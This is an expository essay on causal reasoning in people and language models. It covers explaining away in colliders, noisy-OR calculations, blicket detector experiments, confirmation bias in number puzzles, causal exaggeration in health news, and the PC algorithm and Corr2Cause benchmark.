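There is a sound reason to slightly prefer the larger community, although Mai and colleagues treat this preference as an illusion because the proportions are equal. Someone who began by considering every proportion of good deeds equally likely would estimate 19/28, or 68%, for the larger community and 10/15, or 67%, for the smaller. A reasoner who noticed this tiny gap would choose the larger community every time, so repeated choices can make a weak preference look like a strong belief.

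A control test gives better evidence of error. Mai and colleagues changed the larger community's record to 16 good deeds and 8 bad, so the smaller one was better even by that calculation. GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller community only 31% of the time. When the two groups had equally many statements, it usually preferred the one with the higher proportion of good ones. So it could use proportions, but the number of good deeds often influenced its choice more.

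Step-by-step reasoning cut the average gap between models and people from 31 percentage points to 20 for the communities, and from 9 to 6 for the companies. Mai and colleagues also recorded how the internal signals of three small models changed when they told the models in a prompt that only proportions mattered. When they added part of that change to the models without the prompt, the models chose the smaller community 18 to 29 points more often. Those signals can evidently influence the choice, but this doesn't explain why the models prefer the larger group.

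The third task used two stories. In one, the owners of three rival building firms stay at the same guesthouse, and later all three firms raise their prices. Mai and colleagues take 4, "uncertain", as the right answer, but a reader could reasonably suspect price-fixing. The four models in a follow-up test responded to evidence. Their average ratings fell to about 2.6 when the supposed effect came before the supposed cause, and rose to between 6.6 and 7 when records proved the connection. GPT-5.2 gave 6.98 with that proof and 6.24 without it, so even its ratings of the ambiguous stories left very little room for doubt.

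## One effect with two possible causes

In the pill experiments, people had to work out from records whether one thing caused another. People who already know what the causes are can still make mistakes when they reason from an effect back to its causes. Psychologists often study this with a collider, where either of two separate causes can produce the same effect.

*Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary island where several kinds of mosquito carry the same fever. If you catch it, you should think it more likely that a Reb mosquito has bitten you, and more likely that a Mar mosquito has. If a test then reveals a Reb bite, that bite accounts for the fever, so a Mar bite becomes less likely again. Psychologists call this explaining away. If the test instead rules out a Reb bite, a Mar bite becomes even more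 likely, because something must have caused the fever.

If the two kinds bite independently, then before you know whether you have the fever, learning of a Reb bite should not change how likely you think a Mar bite is. Once you know you have the fever, the two causes become correlated, just as looking only at people who had survived to 65 created a correlation between education and a gene in Glymour's example.

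### Working out the numbers

The noisy-OR model shows how large these changes should be. A logical OR is true whenever at least one of its inputs is true. In the noisy version a cause can be present and fail to produce the effect, and the effect can also occur without any of the listed causes. Each cause has a strength m (its causal power, in Cheng's sense), and b is the background rate, the chance of the effect when neither cause is present. For two causes,

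P(E | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)<sup>C₁</sup> × (1 − m₂)<sup>C₂</sup>

where C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The effect fails to occur only if the background and every cause that is present all fail to produce it.

Suppose that there are only two kinds of mosquito, that each has a 50% chance of having bitten a visitor, and that m = 0.8 for both and b = 0.1.

| Reb bite | Mar bite | Chance of fever |
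|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 |
| No | Yes | 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964 |

The four rows are equally likely beforehand, so the chance of a Reb bite after some piece of news is the total for the remaining rows with a Reb bite, divided by the total for all the remaining rows:

- **Fever, and nothing known about Mar.** All four rows remain, and the chance of a Reb bite is (0.82 + 0.964) / (0.1 + 0.82 + 0.82 + 0.964) = 0.66.
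- **Fever, and no Mar bite.** Only the first two rows remain, and the chance is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.1) = 0.89.
- **Fever, and a Mar bite.** Only the last two rows remain, and the chance is 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82) = 0.54.

A Mar bite therefore brings the chance of a Reb bite most of the way back to its starting value of 0.5. The difference between the last two results, 0.89 − 0.54 = 0.35, is a convenient measure of explaining away.

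### What students do

Rehder and Waldmann (2017), in *Failures of explaining away and screening off*, gave 48 students at New York University 11 questions about colliders, set in sociology, economics or the weather. In the sociology setting, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. A student might learn that a society has high mobility and low interest in religion, and then rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is to have high urbanization. The causal links varied between students, and some read instead that high urbanization lowers mobility. This variation made no significant difference, so the students were probably not relying on what they knew about cities.

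They understood the basic idea and rated the effect as more likely when more of its causes were present. But they explained away only weakly, and they thought one cause was more likely when the other was present, even when they knew nothing about the effect. Rehder and Waldmann call this the rich-get-richer principle, since a cause gains support merely because something associated with it is present.

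People may explain away too little simply because the correct change in probability seems too small to matter. Cruz and colleagues gave 37 people the mosquito problem with exact probabilities, and asked only whether a new fact made a certain kind of bite more likely, less likely or neither. When the fever was certain and the test ruled out one kind of bite, 66% of answers correctly said the other kind was now more likely. When the test found a bite, only 35% correctly said the other kind was less likely, about what guessing would produce. But the correct change averaged 16 percentage points in the first case and only 4 in the second. Cruz and colleagues also suggest that some people assume the causes interact, as if the two infections reinforced each other, which would weaken explaining away.

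### Language models on the same questions

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) asked four models the 11 questions. The first column of the table shows how closely each model's ratings followed the students', where 1 means that both ranked the answers in the same order.

| Model | Correlation with people | Does one cause raise belief in the other before the effect is known? |
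|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.76 | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.68 | No |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | No |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | Yes, more than in people |

These models did worse at explaining away. None of the four correctly adjusted its rating of one cause both when the other was present and when it was absent. Gemini lowered its rating when told that the other cause was present, but hardly raised it when the other was absent. Claude and GPT-4o raised their ratings a good deal when the other cause was absent, but when it was present, GPT-4o lowered its rating only slightly and Claude raised its rating.

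GPT-3.5 made one of the errors people make, but probably for a different reason. The mutation sampler theory attributes the human error to stopping too soon. It holds that people start by imagining a situation in which everything is present or everything is absent, change one thing at each step, and judge by the situations they have passed through. After only a few steps, most of those situations still resemble the first one, in which the two causes went together. When Dettki and colleagues fitted this theory to the students' answers, it did slightly better than a plain causal model, with an estimate of about 4 steps. The best fit for GPT-3.5 needed about 38 steps, far too many for the starting point to matter much.

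Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?*, repeated the comparison with more than 20 models, and most of the newer ones did not have the earlier trouble with explaining away. On the measure above, the students scored about 0.1. In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, a short report on the same task, Dettki (2025) found that 27 of 30 models explained away at least somewhat, and 24 did so more than people. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 explained away fully and treated the causes as independent. Most of the others also treated them as independent, though eight models changed their estimate of one cause based on the other when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

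Dettki and colleagues then fitted noisy-OR strengths and a background rate to each model's answers. The models that explained away strongly and kept the causes independent had strengths of 0.75 to 0.99 and background rates of at most 0.1. These values mean that each stated cause is almost enough to guarantee the effect, and that almost nothing else can produce it. Most models' answers fit this pattern more closely than people's did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's came close to the extreme.

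### Meaningless names, irrelevant text and step-by-step reasoning

A model might do well on these questions because its training text contains a lot about cities and interest rates. Dettki and colleagues therefore replaced the variables with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig". In other versions they inserted irrelevant sentences, either placeholder Latin or a line about another topic. They ran every version twice, once asking for only a number and once asking the model to think step by step first.

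The effects depended heavily on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave much the same answers whatever the names or distraction, so it did not need familiar words to use the causal structure. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was much less stable when it gave only a number, without step-by-step reasoning. In that condition, it did not explain away at all in the original stories, and its answers had a correlation of about 0.34 with people's. Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.85 and made its answers much more consistent across versions.

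Irrelevant text led more models to treat the causes as connected, though still less often than people did with the clean version. Step-by-step reasoning usually helped, but it slightly weakened explaining away in a few models that were already good at it, including GPT-4o. No people answered the versions with random names or irrelevant text, so it is unknown whether they would have done better than the weaker models.

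Training may matter too. *CausalFlip* (2026) tested models with questions on confounders, chains and colliders. Approaches that relied heavily on wording failed, while training models on the intermediate steps of causal reasoning improved their accuracy.

The best models' correlation with people levelled off at about 0.85. Much of that correlation comes from easy comparisons, such as rating an effect as more likely with two causes than with none. A model can agree with people on all of these and still have neither of their biases, so a high correlation is not strong evidence of human-like reasoning.

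### Are people wrong?

It is tempting to conclude that the models reason correctly and people do not. But the students never learned how strong the causes were, how common they were, or how often the effect occurred without them, so no single probability was correct. The amount of explaining away that makes sense depends on what a person assumes about these things. If each cause has a 50% chance of being present, the noisy-OR model gives:

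| Strength of each cause | Background rate | Other cause absent | Other cause present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

The last row matches the students' level of explaining away, and nothing in it is irrational. Its values fit someone who takes "urbanization causes mobility" to mean that it often does, and who expects mobility to have many other causes. Outside a laboratory, these assumptions are usually wise. For example, a doctor who had heard of only two causes of a cough, and had ruled out one, would be foolish to feel sure of the other.

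This defence probably explains only part of the gap, because the same assumptions must also fit the students' other answers, and they rated the effect as quite likely when causes were present. In the causal model that best fit the students' answers in the 2025 study, the chance of the effect was roughly 23% with no causes, 71% with one and 95% with both. By a similar calculation to the one above, I estimate that these figures imply a difference of about 0.18, twice what the students showed. The estimate is rough because it uses settings averaged over people who may have made different assumptions.

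The answer format may also have made the students look worse. They moved a slider that started at 50, while the models gave a number. The slider could have drawn the students' ratings towards the middle and shrunk every difference between them. Their highest and lowest average ratings were 66 points apart, compared with 95 for GPT-4o.

Unmentioned causes of the effect cannot excuse the other error. Before the effect is known, learning about one cause should not change belief in the other, however weak the causes or high the background rate. Such a change would be justified only if people suspected a hidden link between the causes, such as a common cause of urbanization and loss of religion. The models' instructions state that both causes "can independently bring about" the effect, which means that each can work alone, not that they occur independently of each other. A reader who suspected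 a link could therefore defend this answer. But the students' answers did not depend on which version of the story they read, so a general habit of association seems more likely.

Naming rival causes can also help people reason about them better. In a well-known problem, people overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, because they neglect how rare the disease is. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) cites evidence that people make this mistake less often when the problem explains that harmless cysts can also produce a positive result.

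### A bias about chains

Models have shown signs of a human bias on other causal structures. In *Chain Versus Common Cause*, Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues (2024) asked 323 people how likely one thing was to lead to another, such as how likely loan defaults were to lead to inflation. Some people read about a chain, in which high interest rates lead to defaults and defaults lead to inflation. Others read about a common cause, in which defaults lead to inflation and also to something else. A third group read only that defaults lead to inflation. All three groups should give the same answer, because the link from defaults to inflation is the same in each case.

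Keshmirian and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Luminous, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha. Both people and models gave the link higher ratings when it was part of a chain:

| | Chain compared with common cause | Chain compared with the link alone |
|---|---|---|
| People | +8.7 points | +7.5 points |
| Three models | +3.0 points | +12.2 points |

People may see the middle step of a chain as part of a reliable mechanism. Keshmirian and colleagues argue that because the models learned from text, the bias can be passed on through language and cannot come only from people's experience of acting on the world.

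The resemblance is only partial, though. People rated the common cause and the link alone about equally, whereas the models rated the common cause roughly 9 points higher. This may be partly because the models responded to any extra detail in the story. The human result is also less secure than it looks. Both differences were statistically significant, but the paper's Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, slightly favoured no difference.

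The models' bias also depended on a setting called temperature, which, as in Copycat, controls how random the output is. At zero, a model almost always gives its most likely answer, and GPT-4 rated chains and common causes the same. The difference appeared only at higher temperatures, and it was closest to the human difference between 1.0 and 1.9. Dettki and colleagues ran their collider questions at zero, so their results conflict less with this study than they seem to. Some of their models might also answer more like people at a higher temperature. Researchers could test this by asking each collider question many times and comparing the spread of answers with the spread among students.

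## Finding out by experiment what makes a machine switch on

In the mosquito example, either kind of bite could cause the fever by itself, which is an OR rule. Other effects need several causes together. A microwave oven follows an AND rule because it runs only if it is plugged in and someone has pressed the button. A person who assumes the wrong rule can pick the wrong causes even from good evidence.

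Psychologists study how people find causes by experiment using a blicket detector, a box that lights up when someone puts certain objects on it. These objects, called blickets, look no different from the rest. Any one blicket lights the box under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires all of them, which in most experiments means two. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the task in 2000 to study young children, and researchers have since given versions of it to adults and language models.

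### What children and adults learn by watching

*When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which 25 children, almost five years old on average, and 28 university students saw a machine that followed an AND rule. No single object switched it on, but one pair did. The experimenter then tested new objects. Object D failed three times by itself and E failed once, but the machine lit up whenever D and F were on it together. Participants never saw F tested alone. F might therefore work by itself, with D making no difference, or D and F might need each other. The earlier demonstrations make the second explanation more likely.

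Most of the children (92%) said D was a blicket, compared with 25% of the adults. When the experimenter asked which objects would switch the machine on, 20 of the 25 children included D, but only 9 of the 28 adults did. The two groups evidently disagreed about what would switch the machine on, not just about the meaning of "blicket".

Only 32% of the children who had seen an OR rule demonstrated called D a blicket, so the children were not just saying yes to everything. Adults also made their mistake without the machine. In a version with flowers that made a toy bear sneeze, none of 27 students picked the flower that corresponded to D.

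In *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017) found that preschoolers did better on the machine task than school-age children, who did better than adolescents and adults. The review *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* describes the same difference between low-income children and adults in Peru.

Lucas and colleagues think adults expect an OR rule because they have encountered so many such rules. This expectation is sensible, and the noisy-OR model has it built in. Children seem to lean the same way at first, but they have less experience and change their minds more easily. Another possibility is that children are more willing to try unlikely ideas, and these experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

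### How a test narrows the possibilities

Four objects have 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of blickets, and each set can be paired with either rule, so there are 32 hypotheses. This count includes the case where no object is a blicket. Taken literally, the AND rule would then keep the machine always on, and the OR rule would keep it always off. Each test rules out the hypotheses that don't fit its result.

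Suppose that objects 1 and 2 are the blickets. The same tests then go differently under the two rules:

| Objects on the machine | AND rule | Hypotheses left | OR rule | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | On | 16 | On | 16 |
| 1 | Off | 6 | On | 10 |
| 2 | Off | 1 | On | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | Not needed | – | Off | 1 |

The second and third tests can distinguish between the rules, but the first cannot. Researchers measure the information gained from a test as log₂(hypotheses before / hypotheses after). Halving the number of hypotheses gives one bit, and going from 32 to one gives five.

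Starting with the right pair was lucky. Someone who tests the four objects one at a time will solve an OR machine in four tests, but on an AND machine none of those tests turns on the light, and 12 hypotheses remain. Four tests are also enough for the AND machine if the tester starts with everything on the box and leaves out one object at a time, because the light then stays off only when the missing object is a blicket. The AND rule is therefore no harder in principle, but it is harder for people who begin with single objects, as most of us probably would.

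### Language models at the machine

Early systems did badly. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), Kosoy, Chan and colleagues trained programs by trial and reward for up to three million steps, but the programs still failed on machines left out of their training. In *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), Google's language model LaMDA did worst on causal tasks, including blicket tasks.

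GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the task into a text game for agents, which are language models that take actions and see the results. Each game had four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. At each step an agent could put one object on the machine or take one off, and after at most 32 steps it had to say which objects were blickets. GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models and several smaller models all did worse with eight objects than with four, and they generally did worse under the AND rule. A program that calculated the most informative move at each step solved every game.

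Eight objects allow 512 hypotheses. When GPT-4o had finished exploring, fewer than one wrong hypothesis remained on average under the OR rule, but about 39 remained under the AND rule. Part of this gap comes from the set-up, because most objects started on the floor. Random moves also left more wrong hypotheses under the AND rule (about 63, compared with 29 under the OR rule), but GPT-4o's gap was proportionally far larger.

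In one game, DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, added objects to the machine one by one until object 7 made it light up. When R1 took object 7 off, the light went out, and R1 wrongly concluded that object 7 was the only blicket. Object 5 was also necessary and had been on the machine the whole time. R1 could have discovered this by taking object 5 off while object 7 was on.

Poor testing explained only some of the models' errors. GX-Chen and colleagues also gave the models a record of the ideal program's tests, which contained all the information they needed to answer correctly. All the models improved under the AND rule, but only R1 came close to a perfect score. GPT-4o still did better under the OR rule.

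The models also did a text version of the task that Lucas and colleagues had given to children and adults. Like the adults, most models favoured the OR reading even when given evidence for an AND rule. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have picked up this bias from human writing, but they call the idea speculation and did not test it.

The comparison with children's exploration is less convincing. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) let 85 children aged four and five experiment with three objects. Children who had seen both kinds of machine tried about 5.4 of the seven possible combinations, whichever rule applied. The language models tried fewer combinations under the OR rule, which GX-Chen and colleagues see as a sign of bias. It could equally be sensible, since a few tests of single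 objects may already have revealed the answer.

The researchers addressed this by making the model consider more hypotheses. The model first listed many hypotheses, and the researchers removed duplicates and told it to treat the rest as equally likely. It then chose tests to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, crossed off those that the results contradicted, and repeated the process. With enough hypotheses at the start, the gap between the two rules disappeared. Reasoning for longer did not have this effect. Two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, eliminated hypotheses more slowly under the AND rule when set to a higher reasoning effort.

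A written plan can help too. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test objects singly, then in combination, then review the evidence and check its conclusion. In a game where the rule changed partway through, this plan accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy. A separate monitor helped the model detect that the rule had changed.

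### Choosing one's own tests

Lucas and colleagues gave adults a fixed demonstration, so the adults might have done better if they could have experimented themselves. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 306 adults and six language models. The paper shares several authors with the 2025 study. The researchers called the active objects "nexioms" in case any participants already knew about blickets.

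A third of the adults chose which combinations of four objects to test and when to stop. Each person in a second group watched the tests and results of one person in the first. Under the AND rule, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. Both groups had the same evidence, so they must have used it differently. A result may be more useful when it answers a question the person already had. Those who chose their own tests may also have paid more attention.

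A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests instead. Only 12% of them found the right objects under the AND rule, far fewer than in the group that just watched. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning a test helps only if the planner sees its result. This is plausible, but it must also have been confusing to ask about one combination and get an answer about another.

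The language models also chose their own tests, on 24 machines for each rule. A full solution required both the right objects and the right rule.

| | Full solutions, AND rule | Full solutions, OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| People who chose their tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
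| DeepSeek, reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek, chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

People and all six models did worse under the AND rule, so the gap that GX-Chen and colleagues described is real. But it looks less like a fixed bias than it did in 2025. For people, it shrinks with evidence. Those who solved an AND machine ran 11.2 tests on average, compared with 9.6 for everyone, so those who failed must have averaged only about six, roughly as many as people ran under the OR rule. They may have stopped too soon, though they may also have been less careful in general.

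The gap is smaller in more capable models. GPT-5 missed only two AND machines and solved a larger share than people did. It also learned from human writing, so a strong enough model can overcome any OR bias that writing contains. Samiei and colleagues stress that even the strong models did worse than the "top" human explorers, but they defined that group as people who had got everything right. The model scores are also less precise than they look, because the 24 machines were only six different arrangements, each repeated four times.

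Models and people can also make different mistakes even when the gap is similar. When models chose the wrong objects, they usually got just one wrong, which was less common among people. DeepSeek's reasoning model had done nearly perfectly in 2025 when it was given ideal evidence, but it solved only a third of the AND machines here. The versions may differ, but its main weakness was probably in choosing tests rather than interpreting the results. Samiei and colleagues tested the models only on evidence the models had gathered themselves, so GPT-5 might still favour the OR reading of an ambiguous demonstration like the one with D and F.

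### Tests that fit the guess

R1 checked its guess about object 7 but never tried the test that would have shown that another object mattered. Psychologists use the term "confirmation bias" for the tendency to look for support for one's own guess. Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, published in 1960, is a classic demonstration.

Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers, learn whether each one fitted, and announce the rule when they thought they had it. Someone who suspects "numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both fit, but the actual rule was any three increasing numbers. Trying 1, 2, 3 is more useful because it breaks the suspected rule, so if it fits, the guess is wrong.

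Six of the 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement, and 21 found it eventually. Before their first announcement, the six made 1.79 tests that did not fit their current guess for every test that did, while the others made 0.24.

Testing cases that fit one's guess can show that the guess is wrong, as the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. Suppose the guess is "even numbers" and the true rule is "even numbers going up by two". The set 8, 4, 2 fits the guess but not the rule, so the answer will be "no" and the guess will be refuted. Such tests mislead people mainly when the true rule is broader than their guess, as it was in Wason's task.

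In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave similar number puzzles to eight models. Three ran both with and without written reasoning, making eleven set-ups in all. Most of the hidden rules were broad, like Wason's. All eleven set-ups favoured tests that fitted their guess, running between 0.14 and 0.72 tests that went against it for each one that fitted. Depending on the set-up, they found the rule in 6% to 73% of games.

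Models that tried to disprove their guesses more often tended to solve more puzzles, but other factors mattered too. When Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio of tests meant to disprove its guess to tests that fit it fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that help people with Wason's task. With the first, the solver picks a property of the last set of numbers and tests its opposite. With the second, the solver looks for two rules, one for sets labelled "DAX" and one for all the rest, labelled "MED", and so has as much interest in a "no" as in a "yes". In the six models that wrote out their reasoning, these instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The other five models did a little better with the first instruction and slightly worse with the second.

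The advice to test opposites also helped on the blicket machine, raising Qwen3-32B's success rate with written reasoning from 57% to 86%. Jhaveri and colleagues then trained two Qwen models on tests the models themselves had proposed in the number puzzles while following this advice. After training, the models did better on blickets without the advice, though not as well as models that were given it. They seem to have learned something about choosing tests that was not specific to numbers.

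## From a list of correlations to a causal claim

People can find out what lights up a blicket detector by placing objects on it, but most can't run an experiment on whether a food prevents cancer. They rely instead on reports of research, many of which contain only correlations.

### What readers take from "associated with"

Careful researchers write that one thing is "associated with" another. In three studies, Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people still draw causal conclusions from this wording. People took "X is associated with Y" to mean that Y causes X, but they took "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" to mean that X causes Y.

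Neither sentence contains a causal claim, but the readers may have been guessing what the writer meant, as people do in any conversation. Few writers would mention that a food is correlated with a higher risk of disease unless they thought that avoiding the food might help. The guess is reasonable, but it produces a false belief if the writer meant only a correlation. Reports also often suggest why two things might be related, and *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* found that such explanations can themselves lead readers to believe that one causes the other.

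*Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies* asked students to judge causal claims based on correlational studies and explain their reasoning. The students often accepted claims that the evidence did not support. A teaching exercise substantially reduced this error.

Teaching can also produce the opposite mistake. In *Improving the teaching of "correlation does not equal causation" in Introductory Psychology*, instructors describe students who thought that a correlational study rules out a causal relation. To detect this mistake, they wrote a multiple-choice question about a correlation between mood and social media use. Students who answered correctly had to recognise that one could be causing the other, although the study had not shown it.

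### From the journal to the headline

Many people read only the news story, which journalists often base on a press release. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the original journal articles and the news coverage. Of the main claims based on correlations, 33% had stronger causal wording in the press release than in the journal article.

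According to a summary in *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, 81% of news stories exaggerated when the press release did, compared with 18% when it did not. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* found similar rates for press releases from journals, 80% and 26%. Researchers exaggerate too. Reviewers of the 50 health articles shared most online judged that 34% of the academic studies and 48% of the media articles about them overstated the evidence for a cause.

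The claim that press releases cause much of the exaggeration in the news also rests on a correlation. An exciting topic might lead press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently. *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial, tested the claim by suggesting changes to the wording of some press releases. Headlines matched the strength of the evidence 56% of the time for those press releases and 52% of the time for the rest. For the main claims in the stories, the rates were nearly the same (62% and 60%). The true effect of changing a press release may be larger, because the comparison includes press releases that were already accurate and ones where the press office ignored the suggestions.

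In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) asked three language models to act as journalists and write headlines for 100 abstracts. The abstracts reported meaningless correlations from a website that collects them, such as one between the number of Will Smith films and electricity generation in Kosovo. GPT-4o-mini wrote causal headlines for 35% of the abstracts and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the fewest causal headlines, at a rate close to the 22% an earlier study found in press releases written by people.

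All three models wrote more causal headlines when the user wrongly described the relationship as causal. The increase was largest for GPT-4o-mini, at 17%. In a later test, part of their work on pills and superstitions, Carro and colleagues expected the models to be more careful when writing as researchers than as journalists. But Gemini was slightly less careful as a researcher. 67.7% of its titles were correlational, compared with 70.7% as a journalist.

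The human figure of 22% is only a rough comparison, because it comes from press releases about real research. The instructions also called for a "catchy and engaging" headline, and "Will Smith Movies: The Surprising Force Behind Kosovo's Electricity Surge" reads like a joke. A model or a newspaper's headline writer might write that and still answer correctly if asked whether the films generate electricity, so exaggerated headlines are weak evidence that either one mistakes correlation for causation.

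### Is a correlation evidence of a cause?

The students who thought that a correlation rules out causation had overextended the slogan "correlation does not imply causation." *Correlation Does in Fact Imply Causation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this slogan has done harm. The statistician Ronald Fisher, for example, spent years insisting that the correlation between smoking and lung cancer did not prove a causal link, a position the tobacco industry welcomed. The essay's main claim is that every correlation that isn't a coincidence comes from a causal link, even if it is only a shared cause.

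Commenters found exceptions. For example, the Moon is moving away from the Earth while the Andromeda galaxy is approaching the Milky Way, so the two distances are strongly negatively correlated but have no causal connection. Venetian sea levels and London bread prices are a similar case. The author responded by limiting the claim to independent measurements.

The essay also overstated how easily one can rule out coincidence. It set the confidence in a causal link at one minus the p-value. The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if the two things are unrelated. But someone who tests 1,000 unrelated pairs should expect about 50 to have a p-value below 0.05 by coincidence. The author withdrew the formula after a commenter objected to it.

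Even if there is a causal link somewhere, it may not be the one that interests us. *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* argues that indirect links far outnumber direct ones. Asked whether this was right, the causality researcher Ilya Shpitser replied that a path of arrows from A to B in a causal diagram normally makes them correlate, but so do many other paths, such as one from a shared cause. Pairs in which one thing causes the other therefore cannot outnumber correlated pairs, and there are usually many more non-causal paths than causal ones.

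How much this matters depends on the network's shape as well as its size. If one cause has three effects, all six pairs of variables correlate, and three are causal. If it has nine effects, 45 pairs correlate and only nine are causal. But if ten variables form a single chain, each causing the next, all 45 pairs are causal, directly or indirectly. Nobody knows which shape is more typical of medicine or economics, so the essay's argument is a good reason for caution, but we can't use it to estimate what share of correlations are causal.

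The two essays are compatible, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10% of the foods in a survey affect a disease, that all of these correlate with it, and that 40% of the foods with no effect do too. Then the probability that a correlated food affects the disease is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or about 22%. The correlation more than doubles the probability of an effect, but an effect is still unlikely.

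### What a list of correlations can establish

A single correlation cannot show which way a causal link runs, but several together sometimes can. Suppose A and C are independent but each correlates with B. In the mosquito example, A and C could be the two kinds of bite and B the fever. If B caused both A and C, or if A caused B and B caused C, A and C would correlate. They don't, so B must be their common effect (A → B ← C).

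This argument needs two assumptions. One is that there are no hidden common causes. For example, Reb mosquitoes might be harmless but live in a swamp that causes fever in some other way. Reb bites would then correlate with fever without causing it.

The other assumption, called faithfulness, is that causal effects never cancel out exactly. If a light comes on when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, both coins help determine whether it comes on, but neither correlates with it alone. A good thermostat can also hide a causal link, because it keeps the temperature so steady that the temperature barely correlates with how hard the heater is working.

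Now suppose instead that A and C do correlate, but become independent once B is known. Three graphs fit:

- A → B → C
- A ← B ← C
- A ← B → C

As with the two stories about ice cream and heat, more data of the same kind will not show which graph is right. A may cause B, but that does not follow from the evidence.

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, applies this reasoning to any number of variables. For the first case, in which A and C are independent, it works like this:

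1. Link every pair of variables, without arrows: A–B, B–C and A–C.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent, either outright or once some others are known. This removes A–C. Record which variables had to be known, which here is none.
3. Find any two unlinked variables that both link to a third. If the third was not among the variables recorded for that pair, point both arrows at it. A and C both link to B, and B was not needed to make them independent, so the result is A → B ← C.
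4. Add any further arrows that are needed to avoid loops and to avoid creating new common effects. There are no links left to direct.

In the second case, A and C become independent only once B is known, so step 2 records B. Step 3 then adds no arrows, and the causal direction remains undetermined.

Step 4 matters when there are more variables. Suppose that fever correlates with absence from work, and that absence becomes independent of both kinds of bite once we know who had a fever. If the arrow ran from absence to fever, fever would be a common effect of absence and bites, so absence and bites would be independent before we knew who had a fever. But absence and bites are correlated, so the arrow must run from fever to absence. The algorithm can infer this direction without an experiment or any information about what the variables mean.

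### Corr2Cause

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, turned this kind of puzzle into a test called Corr2Cause. They generated every distinct causal graph with two to six variables, 6,325 in all, and grouped those that imply the same correlations. For each group, they listed the correlations in words and added a causal claim, such as that one variable directly or indirectly causes another, or that two variables share a cause or an effect. The claim counts as valid only if it is true in every graph in the group.

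A simple item might describe a "closed system" of three variables, meaning there are no hidden ones, in which A correlates with B, B correlates with C, and A is independent of C. The claim "A directly causes B" is then valid. It would be invalid if A and C instead correlated but were independent given B.

Only about 15% of the claims in the test are valid, so a program that always answers "invalid" is right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a model's "valid" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of valid claims that it finds):

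F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that never answers "valid" scores zero.

| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "invalid" | 84.8% | 0 |
| Random guessing | 62.8% | 20.4 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 15.2% | 26.4 |
| GPT-4 | 64.6% | 29.1 |

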